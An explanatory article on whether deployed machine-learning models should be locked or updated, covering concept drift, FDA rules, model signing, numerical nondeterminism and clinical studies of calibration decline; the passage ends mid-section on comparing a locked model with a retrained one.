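# Locking deployed machine-learning models or updating them: fixed behaviour and concept drift

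## What are a locked model and concept drift, and why do they conflict?

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a patient's blood results, into a prediction, such as the probability of infection. Developers choose a general form for the function, with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and run a training procedure that sets those numbers so that the predictions fit a collection of past examples. Each example pairs an input with the correct answer, called the label. In medical imaging, the label is often the pooled opinion of several specialists, so labels can be scarce and slow to arrive.

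*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) divides the work on a deployed machine-learning model into four stages: preparing the data, training the model, verifying that it meets its requirements, and deploying it in the software that people use. The last stage includes maintenance, when the owner can either lock the model, leaving its parameters exactly as they were when it passed verification, or change them as new data come in. Locking keeps the model in use identical to the one that was tested, but the relation between inputs and correct answers can still change. When this happens, which is called *concept drift*, a locked model keeps giving answers based on the old relation.

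### Locked, retrained and adaptive models

The best-known definition of a locked model comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical software before it goes on sale. Its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that always returns the same result for a given input and "does not change with use". The examples range from a static look-up table to a complex classifier, so a locked model need not be simple. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA splits that process into a learning stage, which works out a change from new cases, and an updating stage, which puts the changed version into service.

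A common arrangement between a model that never changes and one that continually updates itself is to lock each version and replace it periodically. Suppose three hospitals install the same infection model on the same day. The first never changes it. At the second, the manufacturer replaces the model each January with a new version, fitted to data from the past year's patients and tested before release. At the third, the model adjusts its own parameters whenever a laboratory confirms or rules out an infection. If each hospital reruns the same old patient record over time, the first always gets the same output. The second gets the same output between releases and perhaps a different one after the next release. The third may get different outputs from one day to the next, without anyone having decided to change the model.

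Scheduled retraining and adaptation both use new data, but a retrained version goes into service only after somebody has tested it, and from then on it is as fixed as the version it replaced. The 2019 paper allows locked algorithms to have manual processes for updates and validation. A later FDA glossary is stricter and describes a locked model as one whose parameters or configuration "cannot be updated", which, read literally, would exclude the second hospital's model. The two texts agree if the lock applies to a version of the model and not to the product, so that a retrained product is a series of locked models.

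### What can change in the data

Write X for the input and Y for the label. On any date t, a joint distribution P_t(X, Y) describes how often each combination of input and label turns up. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, split it into two factors:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(Y|X)

The first factor is the mix of inputs, such as the share of patients who are elderly. The second is the probability of each label given the input. *Distribution shift* is any change in the joint distribution over time, which means that one or both factors have changed.

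*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. In winter, the detector receives kinds of pictures that were missing from its training data, though what counts as a car is the same in snow.

*Concept drift* in the narrow sense is a change in P(Y|X). Barboza and colleagues give the example of a patient who develops resistance to a drug, so that the same dose no longer has the same effect. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a tax law reform, after which the attributes that used to mark a compliant taxpayer may no longer do so. The change may affect only some inputs. Webb and colleagues note that when criminals invent a new kind of fraud, the probability of fraud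 changes for transactions that resemble the new scheme but can stay the same for all others.

Terminology varies between papers, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in P(Y|X), among them concept shift, conditional shift and population drift. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution, because both of its factors, P(X) and P(Y|X), carry information about the environment. Webb and colleagues also use this broad definition. The narrow definition, a change in P(Y|X), is more useful for questions about locked models, because only that kind of change can turn the best answer for a given input into a wrong one.

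The term "concept drift" goes back at least to Schlimmer and Granger (1986), whose *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* described STAGGER, a program for learning categories that may change during learning. Their example was a fox that must revise its model of prey as the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. They also recognized that a single wrong prediction may be noise or may be the first sign that the concept has begun to change. This difficulty still occupies designers of drift detectors, which are procedures that raise an alarm when a data stream appears to have changed.

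*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) explains that a concept often depends on context missing from the inputs, and drift can occur when that context changes. In one of the paper's examples, a program learned to shift work between computers in a cluster using only the lengths of the processor and disk queues. Whether a given queue length meant that a machine was overloaded depended on the type of work running, which the inputs did not record. When the type of work changed, so did the correct interpretation of the same queue length. Drift in P(Y|X) therefore depends partly on what X contains, and adding the missing variable to the inputs removes some of the drift.

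Sources disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change and treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept, while Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical drift. Both can be right for a locked model. If the model takes the date as an input and was trained on several years of data, its function already includes the seasonal cycle, but without the date the cycle will look like drift.

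Researchers also classify drift by its pace. The definitions below follow *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on a generator of artificial data streams, and the examples come from Webb and colleagues.

- Abrupt drift happens in a single step, as in a market crash.
- Gradual drift has a period in which old and new concepts coexist before the new one takes over. Webb and colleagues call this probabilistic drift. Their case is a faulty sensor and its replacement, which engineers switch on and off in turn during testing.
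- Incremental drift is a slight change at every step. As banks replaced old payment cards with chip cards, the types of fraud that the new cards made possible became steadily more common.
- Recurring drift brings an old concept back, as when someone uses a phone app one way at home and another way at work.

The pattern of drift matters to anyone deciding whether a model should be locked. Abrupt drift makes a locked model wrong all at once, and somebody will probably notice. Incremental drift makes it worse gradually, so there is no particular day on which it stops being good enough. With recurring drift, a model that fails in January may be right again in June, so an owner who discards it in February may lose a model that would have been useful later.

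### A fixed function with a moving risk

Call the locked model f. A loss function sets a penalty for each prediction once the true label arrives, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of f is its average loss over the cases that come up on date t:

R_t(f) = E_{P_t}[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here E stands for the expected value under the distribution P_t. The lock ensures that f has no subscript t. It cannot take the subscript off R, because the average runs over whatever cases the world supplies on that date. Written out in full, the risk is

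R_t(f) = Σ_x P_t(x) Σ_y P_t(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift, only the weights P_t(x) change, and the inner sum stays the same. Suppose the car detector errs on 2% of pictures taken in clear weather and 20% of those taken in snow. If snow goes from 5% of the pictures to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 9.2%, even though the model's parameters have not changed. Concept drift changes the inner sum, so the same prediction for the same input now has a different loss. A model that gives the best possible answer for every input will still do so under covariate shift, but no fixed model is guaranteed to do so under concept drift.

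Updating replaces f with a new function f_t, which may well have a lower risk today, but the test before release measured f, so there is less evidence about how f_t behaves. The evidence about a locked model is thorough, but it was gathered under conditions that may no longer hold. An update may also fail to help. Widmer and Kubat cite theoretical work by Helmbold and Long, which starts from the observation that tracking a concept is impossible if nothing limits how it may change. In Helmbold and Long's extreme case, the concept flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, so learning from the past is useless. The guarantees they prove hold only when drift is slow enough.

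### A worked example: the same test at two prevalences

A locked test for a disease might have 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people with the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people without it). At first, 20% of the patients tested have the disease. Later, perhaps because doctors have started to order the test for people with milder complaints, only 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
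|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180/260, about 69% | 18/116, about 16% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |

The test is the same on both dates, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from more than two thirds to less than one fifth. A doctor who learned to trust the alarms on the first date will send many healthy people for further procedures on the second.

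Whether risk changes with the date depends on the chosen loss, and the last row of the table shows that this choice can hide a change that matters to the people using the model. If all errors count equally, R_t(f) is 0.10 on both dates, and a monitor that tracks accuracy will not detect any change. If a missed case counts as much as ten false alarms, the risk falls from 0.28 to about 0.12 because there are fewer cases to miss. Yet the test has become less accurate than a rule that never raises an alarm. That rule would have been right 80% of the time on the first date and 98% on the second, while the test was right 90% of the time on both.

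Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed in the example, so it is not covariate shift, even though only the patients are different. If X is the test result, alarms have fallen from 26% of results to under 12%, and the probability of disease given an alarm has fallen from 0.69 to 0.16. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls the general case prior probability shift, in which P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. P(Y|X) can then change too, because by Bayes' rule it equals P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X), and P(Y) is the prevalence. A change in who gets tested can therefore cause concept drift in the narrow sense, without a new strain of the disease or a new treatment.

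The example assumes that the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which favours locking. But sensitivity could fall, because patients with milder complaints may also have milder disease, which is often harder to detect.

### The update problem

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, called the regulator's version of this conflict the "update problem". After finding a medical model safe and effective, a regulator must decide whether to authorise only the version the maker submitted or also the versions that develop as the model learns. Drugs and ordinary devices seldom raise this question, since a drug's formula does not change in response to the patients who take it.

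Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, observed that every AI/ML-based software product the FDA had cleared or approved so far was locked, and that changing the algorithm would probably require another review. They expected this to discourage makers from updating at all. A new review costs money, takes effort, and may bring a long delay or a refusal, and proposing an update signals that the product already on the market has a deficiency.

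Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the central risks, which they identify as concept drift, covariate shift and model instability. They think the regulator should ask whether a model is reliable overall on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly. They also want it to focus on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, with less weight on plans drawn up in advance for future changes. In *Continuous monitoring is necessary to reduce risk*, an account of the paper from INSEAD, the business school where two of them worked, they warn that both unnoticed parameter updates and new types of data can cause serious mistakes.

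The worked example above supports the first half of this argument. Drift affects both locked and adaptive models, so a one-time choice between them cannot settle whether patients are safe. The second half is more open to dispute. Monitoring depends on labels, which may arrive months after the prediction, and when monitoring does find a fault, the regulator must still decide who may change the model and on what evidence. The FDA went further with advance planning, issuing final guidance in December 2024 on predetermined change control plans, which list future changes that it authorises before they happen. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that AI devices on the market were still locked.

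Gerke and colleagues point out that a model, whether locked or updated, works inside a system of people and payments. That system can change while the algorithm stays locked, so they would treat any approval as provisional. For example, an insurer might start to reimburse only the treatments that the model recommends, and the doctor's right to overrule it would then have little practical effect. An update can also change how people respond to a model. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a retrained patient monitor gives its warning 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before. The monitor's measured performance has improved, but Gerke and colleagues note that nurses and doctors may come to discount an alarm when nothing visible follows it for 15 minutes, which would make care worse.

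## What does locking a model guarantee, and how is the lock enforced?

When a hospital buys a locked model, the maker promises that the parameters in use are the ones that passed the test. Checking this takes several techniques, because the parameters are stored in a file that can change at the maker's office, on a download site, on the hospital's disk or in the computer's memory.

### Pinning, hashing and signing

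Version pinning is the simplest step in locking a model. A hospital's software, for example, requests version 2.3 of the model instead of "the latest version", so a new release does not reach patients until somebody changes the version number in the software. This prevents accidental updates, but it doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, since whoever runs the download server can put different parameters under the same name. Customers who request a dated snapshot of a hosted language model similarly rely on the provider not to change it.

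The hospital can use a cryptographic hash function to check that its copy of the model is the tested version. The function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing one parameter changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same digest under the hash functions now in standard use. If the hospital has the tested version's digest from a source it trusts, it can compute the digest of its own copy and compare the two.

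A signature also identifies the person or company vouching for the file. *Sentry* (2025) describes a signing tool that computes a short hash of the content and then signs that hash. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Large models come as many files, so CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signed list containing the hash of every file. The buyer decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature on the list, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk, and accepts the model only if they all match the list.

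A successful signature check proves to the buyer that nobody altered the files between signing and checking, even if they passed through a third party's website. CoSAI acknowledges that it does not prove the model is accurate or fair. It also does not prove that the files stay intact afterwards, so the guide advises a second check just before the software loads the model into memory. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log of signing events that anyone, not just the buyer, can use to verify a model's signature.

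Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a library and command-line program that sign models of any size, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives users the commands for confirming that IBM signed the files they downloaded. Checking signatures has lagged behind signing, though. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcement on the computers that run them is still manual. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), some models also exceed a terabyte, which makes hashing them on ordinary processors at every stage impractical, and each transformation of a model needs a new hash and signature.

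One such transformation is quantization, which rounds the parameters to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the maker usually signs the original, while many users run a quantized copy, often made by somebody else. That person can sign the copy too, but the signature proves only who made it. To link the copy to the original, a checker has to redo the conversion and get exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models, and none recorded enough about the conversion to allow this. The obstacle was mostly missing documentation. In a trial on four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly after they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, a rounding recipe that the published descriptions left out.

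### Locking the machine

Read-only storage keeps the parameters on a disk or chip that the running program cannot write to. The operator can then be sure that neither a bug nor an intruder who takes over the program will overwrite the stored copy. Outsiders get no proof that it is unchanged, and the copy in working memory is not protected.

Secure boot checks the software each time the device starts. Code built into the hardware verifies the signature of the first program before running it, that program verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system. If the maker extends the chain to the model file, the device will not load unapproved parameters. This protects the maker and the operator, but a remote regulator cannot see that the check took place.

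Remote attestation lets a distant party check what a machine has loaded. The machine's hardware hashes what was loaded and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot extract. The distant party then compares the hash with the ones it expects. Attestation can use a trusted execution environment, which Liu and Tsai define as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This gives a hospital or regulator evidence about a machine it has never seen, provided it trusts the chip's manufacturer. None of these techniques helps if an attacker gets a harmful version signed and shipped as a normal update.

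### What the lock buys

The main benefit of locking a model is that test results continue to describe the system in use. If a maker finds 50 errors in 1,000 test cases, 5% remains a reasonable estimate of the model's error rate on similar cases.

Locking a model also makes audits repeatable. After a patient comes to harm, an investigator can load the archived version, enter the same record and see what the doctor saw. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the outputs of language models, notes that a checker can rerun the model and test whether the outputs match exactly if the model, software and device are all fixed and the software always computes in the same way.

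Some safety arguments rely on a formal proof, for example that no change in brightness below a stated limit can alter how a network classifies a certain image. The proof depends on the network's parameters, so a new version needs a new proof. Even a locked network may not satisfy the proof's assumptions, because *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a proof about the network as a computer runs it requires knowing the order of every arithmetic operation. ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks, does not record that order.

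Finally, a signed digest makes responsibility traceable, since the hospital can show which version made a prediction and who released it. A signature can clear a producer of blame for someone else's tampering, but if the signed version was faulty, the signature helps to prove who released it. CoSAI's suggestion that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability therefore seems too strong.

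### Identical parameters, different outputs

Fixed parameters are not enough to ensure the same output for the same input, as the FDA's 2019 definition requires.

One exception is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random. Operators can make the software always take the most probable token by setting the "temperature" to zero, but outputs still vary.

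The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

A language model's answer to one user can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the result. Software that keeps the order the same for every batch size prevents this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the main cause is not the common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable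 order, because the same computation on the same set of requests gives identical results every time.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect of such differences by running four language models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most probable token. In a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In 32-bit arithmetic it did not vary. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect. On another test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 percentage point. Models that write out long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive to these differences, because one changed token affects everything that follows.

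Errors have less room to build up in a classifier because it gives its answer in one step. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and varied only the conditions they ran under. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of the labels in 226,104 comparisons. In a 16-bit format, it moved the probabilities for one text by as much as 57 percentage points, although labels changed mainly where the two leading classes were nearly tied.

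Kasa and colleagues also prove a condition under which a label cannot change. Let m be the gap between the two highest class probabilities, and let TV be half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. The label stays the same whenever

m > 2 × TV

If a classifier gives one class 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20, the margin m is 0.50, and the label won't change as long as the total variation distance (TV) stays below 0.25. The condition protects only the label, so a hospital that ranks patients by their scores could still see the order change.

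Moving a model to different hardware can have a larger effect. When Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers from a 32-bit graphics processor to a quantized version on an ordinary processor, about 0.3% of labels changed for the most stable design, 5.6% for the least stable, and 39% for the worst single model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a medical language model on ordinary medical questions, first in a standard setup and then split across two graphics processors (*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*). Its outputs differed on about 25% of the questions in two exam-based collections and 46% in a third. The comparison did not establish which outputs were clinically correct, so these figures measure inconsistency, not harm.

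Other hardware comparisons suggest that many differences are slight or rare. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same image classifier with the same program on 75 computer platforms. The platforms fell into as many as 26 groups, and outputs matched to the last bit only within a group. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models on AI chips from several makers. The chip closest to the baseline differed from it on only 0.2% of the models.

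An owner who needs the FDA's definition to hold literally must therefore lock the software, number format, hardware and batching as well as the parameters. Many owners could instead state how much an output may change before they treat the change as a fault. That is probably enough for a classifier whose predictions are rarely close to the decision boundary, but a model that writes long answers needs tighter control.

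### Changes around a fixed model

The largest effect that Kasa and colleagues found came from preprocessing, the steps that prepare an input for the model. Text software often adds blank tokens, called padding, to bring several texts to the same length. In two of the four designs, changing the amount of padding shifted the position assigned to every word. This changed about one label in five in those designs and none in the other two. Even confident predictions could change because the model was receiving a different input, and a hash check on the parameters would not have detected the difference. Numbering only the real words solved the problem, provided that the developers also did so in training.

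Sensors can change too. If a new scanner produces brighter images, the same pixel values may correspond to different tissue, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues (2022), in *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered*, report comments from two American radiology organisations, which wanted manuals to state which equipment and protocols a model supports, and hospitals to use the model only in the settings its validation had covered.

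Many models output a probability, and a separate rule turns it into a decision. Suppose the infection model triggers an alarm at 0.30 and a hospital short of nurses raises the threshold to 0.50. Patients with scores between the two values no longer set off an alarm, so the warning system is less sensitive even though the model has not changed.

User habits are the hardest of these to hold constant. If the model detects 90% of infections and doctors act on 95% of its correct alarms, about 86% of infected patients get a response because of the model. If months of false alarms lead doctors to act on only 60%, the share falls to 54%. Doctors can also trust the model too much. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, describe automation bias, the belief that a result is better because an AI system produced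 it. Doctors with this belief may stop looking for the 10% of infections that the model misses.

A maker can include the preprocessing code and the threshold in the signed list of files. The scanner and the doctors need other safeguards, such as a test after each equipment change and regular reviews of how staff respond to alarms.

### Is a locked model safer?

In *Continual Learning*, a thesis on networks that learn a series of tasks, Lesort (2020) argues that static deployment is probably the safest way to use them. Developers train the model, freeze it, assess it and put it into service, and they can resume training later. Freezing prevents uncontrolled or malicious changes through learning, and a frozen model is easier to assess than one that keeps learning. Lesort also judged the learning methods of the time too unstable to deploy, and his own experiments on harder image datasets gave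 results too unstable to draw conclusions from.

Methods have improved since 2020, but part of the argument does not depend on their quality. A locked model can be tested on a sample of cases, but testing a model that learns in use requires a sample of histories, the sequences of data it learns from, because initially identical copies can diverge after learning from different patients or different labelling errors. A thousand patients at one hospital therefore provide a thousand cases for testing a locked model but only one history for testing an adaptive one.

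Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on assessing medical AI, agree that locked models are easier to evaluate but argue that they are "not *per se* safer". A locked model whose training data are out of date may mislead doctors and do more harm than an adaptive one. They add that updates cost money after the purchase, so poorer hospitals may keep using old versions. The review also reports that adaptive models are more vulnerable to cyber-attack. It collects arguments and does not measure how quickly locked models become outdated.

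The two positions are compatible, because Lesort addresses how well anyone can know a model's risk, while Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues address how large that risk has become. The original test cannot show how far drift will raise a locked model's error rate, or whether an adaptive model will improve or get worse. Which model is safer depends on how fast the world changes and how soon somebody would notice a failure. The lock makes a failure easier to diagnose, because if a locked model's error rate rises, its owner can rule out a change in the parameters.

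## How much do locked models lose in the field?

Studies of ageing models usually track ranking and calibration, which often decline at different speeds. Ranking is the ability to give higher scores to the patients who turn out to be ill. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of kidney injury and about 100 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated for that group. If only 60 do, the model overestimates their risk, even if it ranks them well.

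### The first long measurements

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues fitted seven models to the 2003 admissions of US veterans' hospitals and tested them, unchanged, on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports AUCs of roughly 0.75 and a fall in kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions over the period. All seven models came to overestimate risk. The error stayed small for the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network, but kept growing for the regressions, which add up weighted inputs. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also found stable ranking and worsening calibration in models of death within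 30 days of admission.

EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, deteriorated in a similar way but by more. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died, so its prediction had risen from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Patients had become older, which the formula correctly treated as a higher risk, but surgery and anaesthesia had probably also improved, which the formula could not take into account.

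In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets from outside clinical prediction: 15 on flight delays at US airports, 11 on share prices, four on waiting times at outpatient clinics and two on the weather in Basel. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it at a random later date. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. That figure counts everything from a slow rise in error to a sudden breakdown, so it doesn't measure the typical loss. Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then began to fail, while the performance of a simple regression stayed steady.

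Apart from sampling noise, a locked model's risk can change only if the distribution of cases changes, so Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is separate from drift seems too strong. They based it on having excluded datasets with abrupt changes, but they screened for jumps in the target variable and could have missed slow changes in its relation to the inputs. Their comparison does show that two models can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the same small change.

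For the *Wild-Time* benchmark, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on the earlier years of data for six prediction tasks, then tested them on held-out examples from those years and on examples from later years. Accuracy fell from 98% to 80% for guessing gender from US yearbook photographs, from 79% to 70% for sorting news headlines, and from 58% to 54% for recognising land use in satellite images. For predicting deaths in hospital, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but with standard training the six drops average 11.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the starting performance. Performance did not always decline steadily. The yearbook models did better on photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

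### Recent clinical models

Most of these tests replayed old data, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that doctors were using in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the systems' parameters, inputs or alarm thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation. The table gives AUC and calibration slope for three periods: the validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the remaining months.

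| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: bad outcomes after a CT or MR scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means that the predictions are too spread out. If system A gives two patients risks of 10% and 50%, the predicted odds for the second are nine times those for the first. With a slope of 0.71, the real odds are only about five times as high (9 to the power 0.71).

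In systems A and B, the AUC had barely moved after six months, but the slope had already fallen by 0.13, so a hospital monitoring only the AUC would have seen little wrong. System D was the exception, with the largest loss in AUC and the smallest in slope. Calibration worsened alongside missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that were still pending when the model ran, but this had little connection with changes in patient demographics. These are associations from one organisation, reported by a single author about unnamed products, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Part of the early loss may come from the move to live data, which are often less complete than the records used for validation.

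*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test at an emergency department in Perth, Australia. The team trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The AUC was 0.860 at the start and averaged 0.875 over the six years, so the model's ranking of patients had, if anything, improved. But the average gap between predicted and observed admission frequencies rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points.

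That gap would affect the hospital's bed planning. Adding up the patients' probabilities gives a forecast of the day's admissions, and the average error of this forecast rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds. The department saw about 208 patients a day, so a systematic error of 3.6 percentage points per patient is enough to produce an error of that size. Systematic errors add up across patients instead of largely cancelling out as random errors would. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's decline, because the starting figure comes from the period that supplied its training data. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

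*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss, frozen in 2016, on later rounds of the same US health survey. By 2024 its AUC had fallen from 0.864 to 0.850. In 2016 the number of cases had matched the prediction almost exactly, but in 2024 only 79 people had severe tooth loss for every 100 the model predicted.

### Why calibration often fails first

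A change in how common a disease is can ruin calibration without affecting ranking at all. In prior probability shift, where only the prevalence changes, a move from π₀ to π₁ multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor:

k = [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

With the kidney injury rates from the veterans' hospitals, 7.7% and 6.2%, k is about 0.79. If nothing else had changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 30% would have had a true risk of about 25%. Multiplying everyone's odds by 0.79 leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same, which is partly why calibration fails first.

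It also explains why the repair is cheap. The owner can keep the model and pass its output p through a correction with two numbers, a and b:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p′ is the corrected probability. The number a moves all risks up or down, and b narrows or widens their spread. For the simple change in disease rate, b is 1 and a is the logarithm of k. Estimating two numbers takes far fewer new cases than refitting the whole model. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* notes that full refitting is usually not the leading choice in clinical use, because new samples are often small and a model fitted to them alone may learn chance patterns in them. But the correction cannot improve how the model ranks patients, because as long as b is positive, they stay in the order the old model gave them.

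A locked model can be poorly calibrated for reasons other than age. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a model that researchers tested on 152 later patients, whose characteristics did not differ significantly from those of the original group. The AUC was 0.88, but the calibration slope was only 0.58. A model that overfits its training data shows the same pattern on its first new patients, so a low slope soon after release may have been present from the start.

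Findings also differ on which models keep their calibration best. Davis found that regressions needed more frequent checks than random forests and neural networks. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a hospital readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues that found the opposite. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while two methods built from decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Choosing a particular type of model therefore does not reliably protect against drift.

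How much lost calibration matters depends on how people use the output. According to *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a poorly calibrated model can still rank patients for review, or be used at a fixed threshold whose sensitivity and specificity have been checked on outside data. It cannot support a rule such as "treat above 30%", which assumes that a predicted 0.3 is a 30% risk. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium kept stable AUCs over the years in several hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but an analysis weighing correct alarms against false ones found no loss of clinical usefulness.

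### Models that held up

Mortality models for intensive care in Hong Kong are one of the clearest examples of performance declining slowly. For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers trained a separate mortality model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 2017 model's 0.878. The 2013 model scored highest, at 0.881. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so the older models could still have misjudged absolute risks.

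The Perth model's ranking of patients held up even though its inputs changed a great deal. The shift in recorded reasons for coming to the department exceeded the usual threshold for major instability in all but one quarter. A second model, built to distinguish later patients from those in the training years, had an AUC of 0.70. The reason for the visit was also among the most important inputs for the Perth model's predictions.

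A model may predict just as well after its inputs change, because the relation it learned may also hold for the new cases. Its error rate can even fall if the new mix of inputs is easier. If the share of snowy pictures dropped from 5% to 1%, the error rate of the car detector from the first section would fall from 2.9% to 2.2%. An alarm about changed inputs is a reason to check the predictions, but it is weak evidence that they have become worse.

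Whether a model has "held up" also depends on the comparison. Let f be the locked model and g a model trained on recent data. With R_t for the risk on date t, as before, the loss against the model's own past is

R_t(f) − R_0(f)

and the loss against a current alternative is

R_t(f) − R_t(g)

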